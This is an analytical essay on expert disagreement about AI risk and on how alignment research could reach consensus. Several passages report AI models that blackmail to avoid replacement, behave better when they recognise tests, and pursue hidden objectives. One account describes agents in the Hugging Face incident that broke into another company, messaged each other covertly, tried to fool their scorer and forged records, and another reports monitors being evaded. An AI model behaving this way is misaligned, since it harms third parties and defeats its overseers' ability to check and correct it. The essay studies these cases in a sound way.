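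In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argue that the panel smoothed over disagreements, although it was told to document them as well as consensus. They want the panel to explain how it decides what counts as consensus, present minority positions, and use calibrated language like the IPCC's.

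This complaint is a little unfair to the chapter on economics, which contains forecasts that differ by a factor of ten or more and explains some of the reasons. The chapter also cites a study that found falling employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and a Danish one that found almost no effect. The complaint fits the rest of the report better. For example, in a list of possible futures, the panel expects "mature interpretability tools" in the medium term and self-improving AI agents in the long term, but gives neither a date nor a probability for either. Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, and alignment researchers disagree about how far it will get.

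Some of the sourcing is also weak. The panel cites one theoretical paper from 2015 for its statement that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. The statement is very likely true, but the paper can't show what researchers have achieved since then.

Critics have also questioned the panel's independence. Four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, support the panel's secretariat. Tucker and colleagues accept that none of this is evidence of capture, but they want every member to publish a declaration of interests. That seems reasonable, because even four members can soften the wording of what a panel publishes when it works by consensus.

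Before the panel began its work, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a way to handle disagreement. An advisory council would add footnotes with dissenting opinions and, if it couldn't reach consensus, approve the annual report by a two-thirds vote. The panel could easily have adopted the footnotes, even with little time.

### The Singapore Consensus

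In May 2026 Singapore hosted its second international meeting on AI safety research, and the Singapore Consensus followed in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They agreed on priorities for research and left policy to others. They argued that competitors lose little by working together on safety, at least where the work doesn't reveal valuable secrets.

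The priorities fall under four headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. The contributors gave the last its own heading in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. They want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and safeguards that people can't easily remove from openly released models. They also want ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems.

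A funder could use this list to see which topics a wide range of experts considers important, but it would be less help to a funder who could afford only half of them. Researchers who try to make models better behaved and researchers who assume the model is working against them disagree about which approach is more promising, and each group has a chapter. The contributors didn't have to choose among the topics, and they would have learned more about their disagreements if each had been asked to divide $100 million among them.

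They also agreed on some facts about present systems, and this may be worth more than the list. Employees of competing American and Chinese companies put their names to a document in which AI behaviour that undermines human control is described as a major challenge for safety testing in practice. Companies that sell these systems have a commercial reason to deny this, which makes their employees' agreement stronger evidence.

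| | Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the experts together | The chair picks the writers, and governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The UN Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | Singapore, through a conference |
| Who settles the text | The chair | The members, by a "broad consensus" with no published threshold | Lead writers and a steering committee |
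| How dissent appears | In footnotes or an appendix, if advisers ask | In a general disclaimer | The summary reports a high level of agreement and names no dissenters |
| What the text covers | What the evidence shows, and where experts disagree | Evidence that the members broadly accept | Which research is most urgent |

### What 272 experts feared

A joint text can't show how worried each contributor is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts individually for probabilities instead. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years, such as false information, unemployment and cyberattacks.

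For each risk, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something hard to quantify, such as democracy. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic precautions, it stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

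These numbers are alarming, but the scale makes them hard to interpret. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, so a financial catastrophe could be about as bad as one very destructive storm. American government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths at least 100 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. In their summary of the scale, the level below catastrophic ends at $10 billion and the catastrophic level starts at $100 billion, so it is also unclear where a loss of $50 billion belongs.

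The 18 risks also overlap, so readers shouldn't add up their probabilities. "Competitive dynamics", one of the two rated most severe, means that developers or countries race one another and release unsafe systems. It does harm mostly by making other risks worse. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. If they were 18 descriptions of the same disaster, the chance could be as low as about 22%, the figure for the highest-rated risk.

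An average can also hide a deep disagreement. If nine experts gave a risk a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth gave it 91%, the average would be 10%, although none of them believed that figure. The published margins measure how precisely the researchers know the average, not how far apart the experts are. Saeri and colleagues have published all their data, so other researchers can check for such disagreement.

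The experts were willing to take part in three rounds, and many co-authored the paper. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to commit to that than people who don't, so the averages may be higher than those of AI researchers in general.

For alignment, the most important limitation is how broadly the top-rated risk, "dangerous capabilities", was defined. Experts gave it an average 21.5% probability of catastrophe. It covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through deception, persuasion or weapons design, whether because criminals misuse them, because they are misaligned, or because they fail. Two experts could therefore both answer 20% when one was thinking of terrorists and the other of a system that had escaped its developers' control. AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones are a separate entry among the 24 risks. That entry was not among the five most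 severe, or among the five that stayed above 10% with precautions. The experts may have doubted that misalignment would be catastrophic at all, or only that it would be catastrophic by 2030.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about the question itself, and another round of voting wouldn't have resolved it. The experts also rated the risk to the welfare of AI systems, but the scale had no measure of harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues told them to adapt the human rights column, and several replied that their ratings reflected confusion about how to do this more than a view about the risk.

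### Do these reports confirm one another?

The three bodies and the Delphi study all describe serious risks and inadequate safeguards, but they involve some of the same people and sources. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, and Aleksandra Korolova, a member of the UN panel, both co-authored the Delphi study. The UN panel also relies on the Safety Report for several of its claims about risk.

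This overlap is natural in a small field. It matters little for facts about present systems, which other researchers can check, but more for forecasts. A government should give four warnings about future systems less weight if the groups issuing them share members and sources.

### Is anyone forming a consensus?

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University separates three tasks: generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus among scientists about what it means. He finds "a complete void" in the third task, with no body in AI to do it. He considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available and thinks it should remain a synthesis, since producing it already takes more than 100 people many months.

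He wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to fill it. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and it already runs its reviews on an online system that could let absent researchers take part. He thought international summits were too political for the job. At the first, in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of threats to humanity as a whole, but at the 2025 summit in Paris her successor, JD Vance, said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

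Bommasani wrote before the UN panel existed, and he set it aside in a footnote because its function was unclear and President Trump's remarks to the UN had put its role in doubt. The panel has since produced a report that its members negotiated and broadly accept, so the void is now partly filled. Ressa says the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, which sounds like an attempt to form a consensus and not only to summarise papers.

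But it is the consensus of 40 people who had known one another for a few months. Bommasani's model was the IPCC, which spends years on each report and sends its drafts to outside reviewers. The UN panel plans to consult outside experts more widely now that it has published its preliminary report. Ressa said that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". If so, they may mostly have discovered that they already agreed. Evidence that some members had changed their minds on a disputed question would better support the process, and the panel could report this without naming them.

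NeurIPS would represent the field more fully, with 16,000 researchers instead of 40 appointees. Drafting the text would be harder, because a group that large can vote on wording but can't negotiate it. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, though Bommasani thinks its existing conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. Judging by the survey of 111 AI experts, most attendees probably don't study alignment, so a NeurIPS consensus would be more informative about how AI systems are built and tested than about whether alignment will be hard.

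### How hard is alignment?

The UN panel's members agree that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some already break them. In laboratory tests, models have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. According to the panel, researchers still don't know how to make agents behave as intended, keep them from deceiving their testers, or keep them controllable as they become more capable.

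Calling a problem unsolved leaves open how hard it is. Two researchers can accept all of those statements even if one thinks today's methods have a 95% chance of working on much more capable systems and the other thinks the chance is 5%, because neither has a guarantee. They would still give a government very different advice about whether companies should build such systems soon.

The panel's broad definition of alignment risk also makes agreement easier, because it includes bias and flattery along with deception and loss of control. One member might call alignment unsolved because hiring software discriminates against women, and another because she expects a future system to resist correction.

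Near the end of its report, the panel gives examples of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. They include productivity, jobs, biological weapons, energy use and the effectiveness of regulation, but not the difficulty of alignment. The panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters that gives a median estimate of AI's effect on American productivity for 2030, and a higher estimate if AI advances rapidly. The panel gives no comparable estimate of the chance that current safety methods will fail on more capable systems.

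## Which routes to agreement does alignment research lack?

An expert panel on AI can only report agreement that researchers have reached or nearly reached. Other fields have come to agreement by several routes, and the table gives a rough judgement of how available each is to alignment researchers.

| Route | What happened elsewhere | In alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive experiments | SNO's neutrino counts ended a dispute of more than thirty years | Possible on present models, missing for more capable ones |
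| Independent replication | Many laboratories tested cold fusion within weeks | Partial: quick on open models, rare on the most capable ones |
| Stable objects of study | Physicists could go on measuring muons for decades | Mostly missing |
| Time | Geologists had half a century to find good evidence on drift | Unknown, perhaps very short |
| Turnover | Outsiders brought new ideas into a field after its star died | Partial: many newcomers, few employers |
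| Prestige | Garwin made it easier to say that Weber was wrong | Present, but the most eminent people disagree |
| Assessment bodies | The IPCC gave governments wording they could all use | Present, but with no estimate of how hard alignment is |

### Experiments on systems that don't exist yet

Most disagreements among alignment researchers are about systems more capable than any they can test. Once such a system exists, testing it could be dangerous. The CAST investigators withdrew two heart drugs after dozens of deaths, but nobody could stop a trial of an AI system that had already escaped its developers' control.

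So researchers test weaker models instead, and disagree about how much the results show. An older essay, *Disagreements about Alignment*, places them on a spectrum. At one end, people think a method that works on today's models will also work on systems as capable as humans. At the other, they think success today reveals nothing about such systems.

Suppose two researchers each give a new method a 50% chance of working on much more capable systems, and it then works on a current model. Both think this success was 95% likely if the method will keep working. The optimist thinks it was only 20% likely otherwise, so she should be 83% confident in the method. The pessimist thinks it was just as likely otherwise, because any decent method would pass at this stage, so he should stay at 50%. A larger experiment of the same kind wouldn't bring them to agreement, because they disagree about how well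 current models can stand in for much more capable ones.

Großmann makes the stronger claim that nobody could settle the matter even with the advanced system in front of them. He cites a proof that a finite number of observations can't, in general, certify how a system will behave on an unlimited range of inputs. But no experimental science offers such guarantees, and physicists accepted the SNO result without one. Alignment researchers could do the same with test results if they could agree on which tests are good.

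### The experimenter's regress in AI testing

A model that passes a safety test may be safe, or it may have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. To find out which, researchers need a test that the model can't recognise, but to confirm that they have one, they must already know how the model behaves outside tests. Harry Collins described the same circular problem in the search for gravitational waves. Alignment researchers face an extra difficulty because a model, unlike a gravitational wave, can change its behaviour in response to being measured.

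Researchers have found signs of this problem in real models. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported on a training method meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests it cut the rate of rule-breaking in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied whether the reasoning mentioned a test, the models broke fewer rules when it did, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models getting better at recognising tests. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment with a similar result, in which models given extra training on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks.

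A test provides weaker evidence the more often the model recognises it. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave when nobody was checking, and that their test catches such a model 90% of the time if the model doesn't notice it's being tested. A clean result should then reduce their estimate to about 1%. If such a model notices four tests out of five and behaves well in those, a clean result should only reduce the estimate to about 8%. Nobody knows how often the most capable models recognise tests, so optimists and pessimists can each choose the figure that suits them.

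People can explain away failed tests too. In June 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 handled a company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 55% of runs when its reasoning described the situation as real, compared with 6.5% when its reasoning described it as a test. A pessimist will point out that the model behaved worse when it treated the story as true. A sceptic will reply that the story was so contrived that the model was probably just continuing it the way a thriller would go.

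Tests that a model fails are still more useful than tests it passes. A failure at least shows that the model can produce the behaviour, and other researchers can change the story to see whether the behaviour goes away.

### Replication and models that keep changing

Researchers replicate one another's work quickly when they can get a suitable model. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. By June another team had produced the same effect in openly released models, including one small enough to run on a laptop, and had begun to study what changed inside them.

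This is a good argument that alignment is already an ordinary cumulative science. But it worked because outsiders could run the experiment on other models. The most capable models usually belong to companies that don't release them, and outsiders can't inspect how the companies trained them or afford to train similar ones. The company that sells a model also does much of its safety testing. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's small sample cited an independent replication, which suggests that quick replication is the exception.

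Even researchers with full access have trouble studying the same thing twice. Muons were the same when Fermilab repeated Brookhaven's experiment, but companies replace their AI models within months and eventually withdraw the old ones. By the time a careful study appears, hardly anyone may still use the system it describes.

The people who use AI change as well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial of whether AI tools helped experienced programmers. Programmers using tools from early 2025 seemed to work slightly more slowly. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, according to an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, some programmers left the trial or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. So METR couldn't simply repeat its own experiment, even though nobody had kept anything secret from it.

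General findings are still possible. Doctors learn about heart disease even though every patient is different, and Betley's effect appeared in several model families. But a finding about one model is of little use to the field until somebody has checked it on others, and the next model often comes out before that happens.

### Time, newcomers and famous names

In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause. Planned Obsolescence dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later. Alignment researchers may not have that long. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. An IPCC assessment cycle that began at the time of the survey would not have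 finished by 2027.

Much of such a delay can pass before good evidence exists, though. Alignment researchers might agree as quickly as geologists did on continental drift if they had evidence as strong as the magnetic stripes on the sea floor.

The essay on Planned Obsolescence is hopeful for a related reason. It suggests that fast progress could bring consensus faster too, since there is always something new to test. AI researchers used to argue about whether people would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run without supervision. Those arguments ended when companies did all three. Fast progress probably does help settle questions about what present systems can do. But nobody should want companies to build and run a dangerous system to find out whether alignment methods fail on it.

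Newcomers could in principle change the field's opinions while its established researchers are still alive. Alignment research has plenty of newcomers, but many depend on a handful of AI companies and charitable funders for jobs, grants and access to models. Someone who doubts a company's approach may never apply to work there, and may then lack access to the models she needs to prove her point. If each group mostly recruits people who already agree with it, the field can double in size without anyone changing their mind.

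Eminent researchers can't settle the matter either, because they disagree. Bengio shared his Turing Award with two other pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio turned much of his research to safety. They made concern about AI more respectable, much as senior geologists made the theory of continental drift more respectable. But LeCun thinks such fears are badly exaggerated.

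### The attack on Hugging Face

When researchers can't run the experiment they need, an accident may provide some of the same evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and data.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

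OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But agents found they could leave messages for one another as folder names on a shared server, and reach the internet through it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that used this message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, another safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem.

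The investigators and OpenAI agree on the main facts. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents were trying to pass the test. Many agents described the attack in their chains of thought as outside the task, and most of those agents carried on anyway. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Hardly any considered alerting a person, and the investigators found none that tried.

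ExploitGym instructed the agents beforehand to use only the intended flaw. This case therefore avoids one of Großmann's complaints about the idea of misalignment, that people often decide what a system should have done only after they see the harm.

It was harder to interpret the agents' motives. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In August, OpenAI still called looking up solutions "a primary driver". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym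 had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned information about the scorer as a reason and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. Information about the scorer was the main reason for about 60. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference matters because an agent that learns to fool the scorer might pass any test, including one for safety, whereas looking up answers can only help it pass one. The case also complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that models will behave better when they recognise a test, because these agents were reasoning about a test the whole time and that reasoning led them to attack another company.

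The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the agents' motives. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of the same model. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records, because agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. The forgeries they found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to find. The investigators couldn't run the main model again because OpenAI had locked it away, and OpenAI could redact their report. They faced a version of the experimenter's regress, since they needed a trustworthy model to find out how far they could trust models.

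Others thought motives were the wrong subject. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that basic engineering would have prevented the attack, and that talk of the models' intent lets the company avoid responsibility. According to Gizmodo, the neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly complained that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents in human terms. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends such language because he thinks it makes the agents' behaviour easier to predict. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

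Khlaaf is probably right that better isolation would have stopped the attack. But it also matters why the agents attempted it, because the reason affects what the next model is likely to do. Researchers can investigate this without deciding whether the agents have intentions or feelings.

After the attack, nobody can plausibly claim that AI agents work together against their instructions only in contrived laboratory scenarios. The attack is much weaker evidence about how hard alignment is. OpenAI found that its training had reinforced some complicated kinds of cheating, so an optimist can blame the attack on a mistake that the company can fix, and a pessimist can reply that developers will keep making such mistakes. The 700 agents also don't count as 700 independent results, because nearly all of them were copies of one model and they read the same messages.

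### Should researchers try to settle their disagreements?

Some alignment researchers think their oldest disputes aren't worth tackling directly, because debates rarely change participants' minds. Some evidence for this comes from late 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment will very probably fail, held long written discussions with several researchers who were more hopeful, including Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a question on which their predictions differed. One they did find was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano about 8%.

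In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Paul Christiano had given this an 8% chance of happening by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had given it at least 16%. If we take Yudkowsky's forecast as 16%, an observer who had trusted the two equally should have moved from 50% to about 67% on Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would improve. That is a modest shift for so much discussion, and it is only indirectly about alignment.

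People can also do useful work without agreeing. A researcher who adjusts a model's behaviour and one who assumes the model is working against her can both make it safer, and Zollman's simulations suggest a field benefits when its members try different approaches for a while. This is a good reason not to push everyone towards the same research. Working without agreement is less helpful to a government deciding whether companies may build a more capable system, because the government can't both allow the system and forbid it.

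*Disagreements about Alignment* proposes that researchers seek a more modest agreement, on whether a given programme, if it succeeded, would have contributed meaningfully to aligning a highly capable system. They wouldn't have to agree on which programme is most promising or most likely to succeed. The essay argues that most scientists can skip this step because they can judge a theory by its predictions without examining every assumption. If nobody can test a method on the system it is meant for, somebody has to examine its assumptions instead, and researchers busy improving the method won't necessarily do so.

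Its example is a mathematical AI system that shows its reasoning in steps small enough for people to check. Engineers could improve such a system for years without asking whether the same approach would work for problems that don't break down into easy steps. A critic and a supporter might never agree on whether it would, but they could agree that the approach depends on the answer.

This seems the most useful of the three positions, although it doesn't avoid the main dispute. To say what a success would show, researchers still have to say how far results on weak systems apply to strong ones. But they can do this for one result at a time, before seeing it. For example, OpenAI has promised stricter alignment requirements and more monitoring of its models' chains of thought. Suppose its monitors find no further secret message boards a year later. Optimists will want to call the problem fixed,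 and pessimists will suspect that the agents have found a better hiding place. Both sides could say now what further evidence would distinguish these explanations, because agreeing will be much harder once the result is in.

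## What could replace the missing routes?

When researchers can't run the experiment that would settle a dispute, they can still look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's view of it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political events a year or two ahead. The specialists thought AI was much more dangerous than the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's view.

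Some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly understood each other, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they argued online and met in pairs to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

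At the start, the median worried participant saw a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100, and the median sceptic saw a 0.10% chance. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited new attention to AI from governments and the public, not the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, because each camp could describe the other's best arguments much as the other camp did.

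*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Risk Analysis* with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. The result is not unusual. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. People can also change their minds without moving closer together. In the AI project, five sceptics raised their estimates because of something they had learned or reconsidered, and four lowered theirs.

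### Why a good crux may not narrow the gap

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The best shared one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The answer should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

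Simple arithmetic makes it hard for any crux to do much better. The table uses two imaginary forecasters from Rosenberg and colleagues and assumes that both are considering the same crux. Forecaster A puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, B puts it at 1%, and both think the crux has a 20% chance of occurring.

| | A | B | Gap in percentage points | Gap on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
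| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 | 0.84 |
| If the crux occurs | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| If it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.3 | 1.36 |
| Average of the two outcomes | 25% | 1% | 24 | 1.09 |

Resolving this crux could almost end the dispute, but the expected gap between A's and B's estimates, in percentage points, doesn't shrink. If A expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. Her possible future estimates must therefore average out to her present one, and the same goes for B's. As long as they agree on how likely the crux is, the expected gap can't be smaller than the present gap. It would be larger if one of the answers reversed which of them had the higher estimate.

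A crux can therefore narrow the expected gap only if the two people disagree about how likely it is. The real pair behind the 5% figure did disagree, with the sceptic giving the METR crux a 15% chance and the worried participant giving it 31.5%. They put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and 22.9% respectively. If evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, the worried participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would widen. If evaluators didn't find them, the worried participant would come down to 19.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance for the crux. Since this is lower than the worried participant's own figure, that participant is more likely to be reassured than they expected, which accounts for nearly all of the convergence.

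On those figures, the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they calculated a 5.35% reduction on a logarithmic scale and then applied that percentage to the gap in points. For two estimates a and b, the logarithmic gap works out as:

D = (a − b) × [ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))]

D is the total each person would gain, on a standard forecasting score, by adopting the other's view if the other were right. It gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities, such as B's fall from 1% to 0.41%. By this measure, the crux in the table should widen the dispute by about 30%. Both measures are reasonable, but neither gives the crux any credit for its one-in-five chance of almost ending the dispute.

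A single question could sometimes resolve most of a large disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute imagine two people who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think explosive economic growth would make a catastrophe very likely, but one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Learning whether the growth will happen would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The institute therefore seems too pessimistic in suggesting that people who disagree a lot probably have no such question, because if they had one they would already disagree less.

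The participants didn't find a question like that. The two camps differed most on whether the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before release. The median worried participant thought this 80% likely, and the median sceptic 10%. But the answer wouldn't have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk in either camp. Each camp would learn most from finding out that people it already trusted had changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. A respected dissenter, as Garwin was in the dispute over gravitational waves, might therefore persuade only one camp.

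### Has the crux resolved?

The question stays open until 31 December 2030, and METR's findings from early 2026 aren't enough for a "yes". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

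METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The median sceptic gave the crux a 1% chance in 2023, which now looks too low. But the camps would remain far apart even if the crux resolved "yes". The median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise to 1%, while the median worried participant's would still be 25%.

Most of the participants' own forecasts also run to 2030, but some from the 2022 tournament, where the sceptics were recruited, have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, and the experts gave it 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International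 Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But over all 38 resolved questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to how much danger they saw. An observer should probably trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve. That is only part of the dispute, since someone could expect very fast progress and still think people will keep the systems under control.

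### Flaws that researchers plant

The METR crux depends on evaluators being able to recognise a dangerous model, so they need a way to show that they can. One option is to plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. This avoids the experimenter's regress because whoever planted the flaw knows the right answer, as with LIGO's fake gravitational wave.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of the software that scored its answers. For instance, the model had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and its training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only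 send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

This is good evidence that auditors can find some hidden objectives if they have enough access. Like LIGO's exercise, it is weaker evidence about the kinds that nobody thought to plant. In *AuditBench*, a 2026 collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, auditors found a behaviour more easily when the model had learned it from documents than from examples of the behaviour. Nobody knows which of the two kinds of planted behaviour a natural flaw would resemble more.

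Planted flaws may also be easier to find because researchers still have a copy of the model without them. MINT's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test of this by Fornasiere and four colleagues. They studied activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal workings. The oracles did significantly worse without a version of the model that lacked the flaw. The test was a worst case, in which the flaws were fully developed. It left open whether an oracle trained on an early version of a model could still audit a later one, which is what a company would need if a flaw developed during ordinary training.

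A high score on planted flaws is only a proxy for finding natural ones, and the CAST heart trial showed how badly a sensible proxy can mislead. Companies could test directly whether auditors find natural flaws. When a company discovers one by accident, it could keep the discovery quiet for a few weeks and give the model to auditors who haven't heard about it. Only a few such cases would come up each year, but each would provide as much evidence as many planted flaws.

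### Evaluators inside the companies

The team that failed in 2025 had about as much access as most outside researchers have to the leading models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

METR had already tried something similar. One of its researchers spent some weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and monitors can read it, so METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors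 would be very hard for current models.

Pessimists can cite the first half of this finding and optimists the second, but it gives both sides a much better basis for argument than they could have got from published documents. Embedded evaluators could also help with the problem that models change faster than anyone can study them. METR's study assessed how each company used and supervised its models, and evaluators can repeat this every few months, whichever models the company is using by then.

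The weakness is that evaluators depend on the company they are evaluating. The company can choose which evaluators to admit, restrict what they publish, and decline to invite them back. OpenAI, for example, could redact the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. Even honest evaluators have a reason to phrase their criticism gently if they hope to return next year. A written contract that guarantees access and the right to publish would help, and so would admitting rival groups, including one that doubts the company's whole approach. If evaluators published a finding that the company had wanted to keep private, that would be a good sign that the arrangement works.

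### AI systems as alignment researchers

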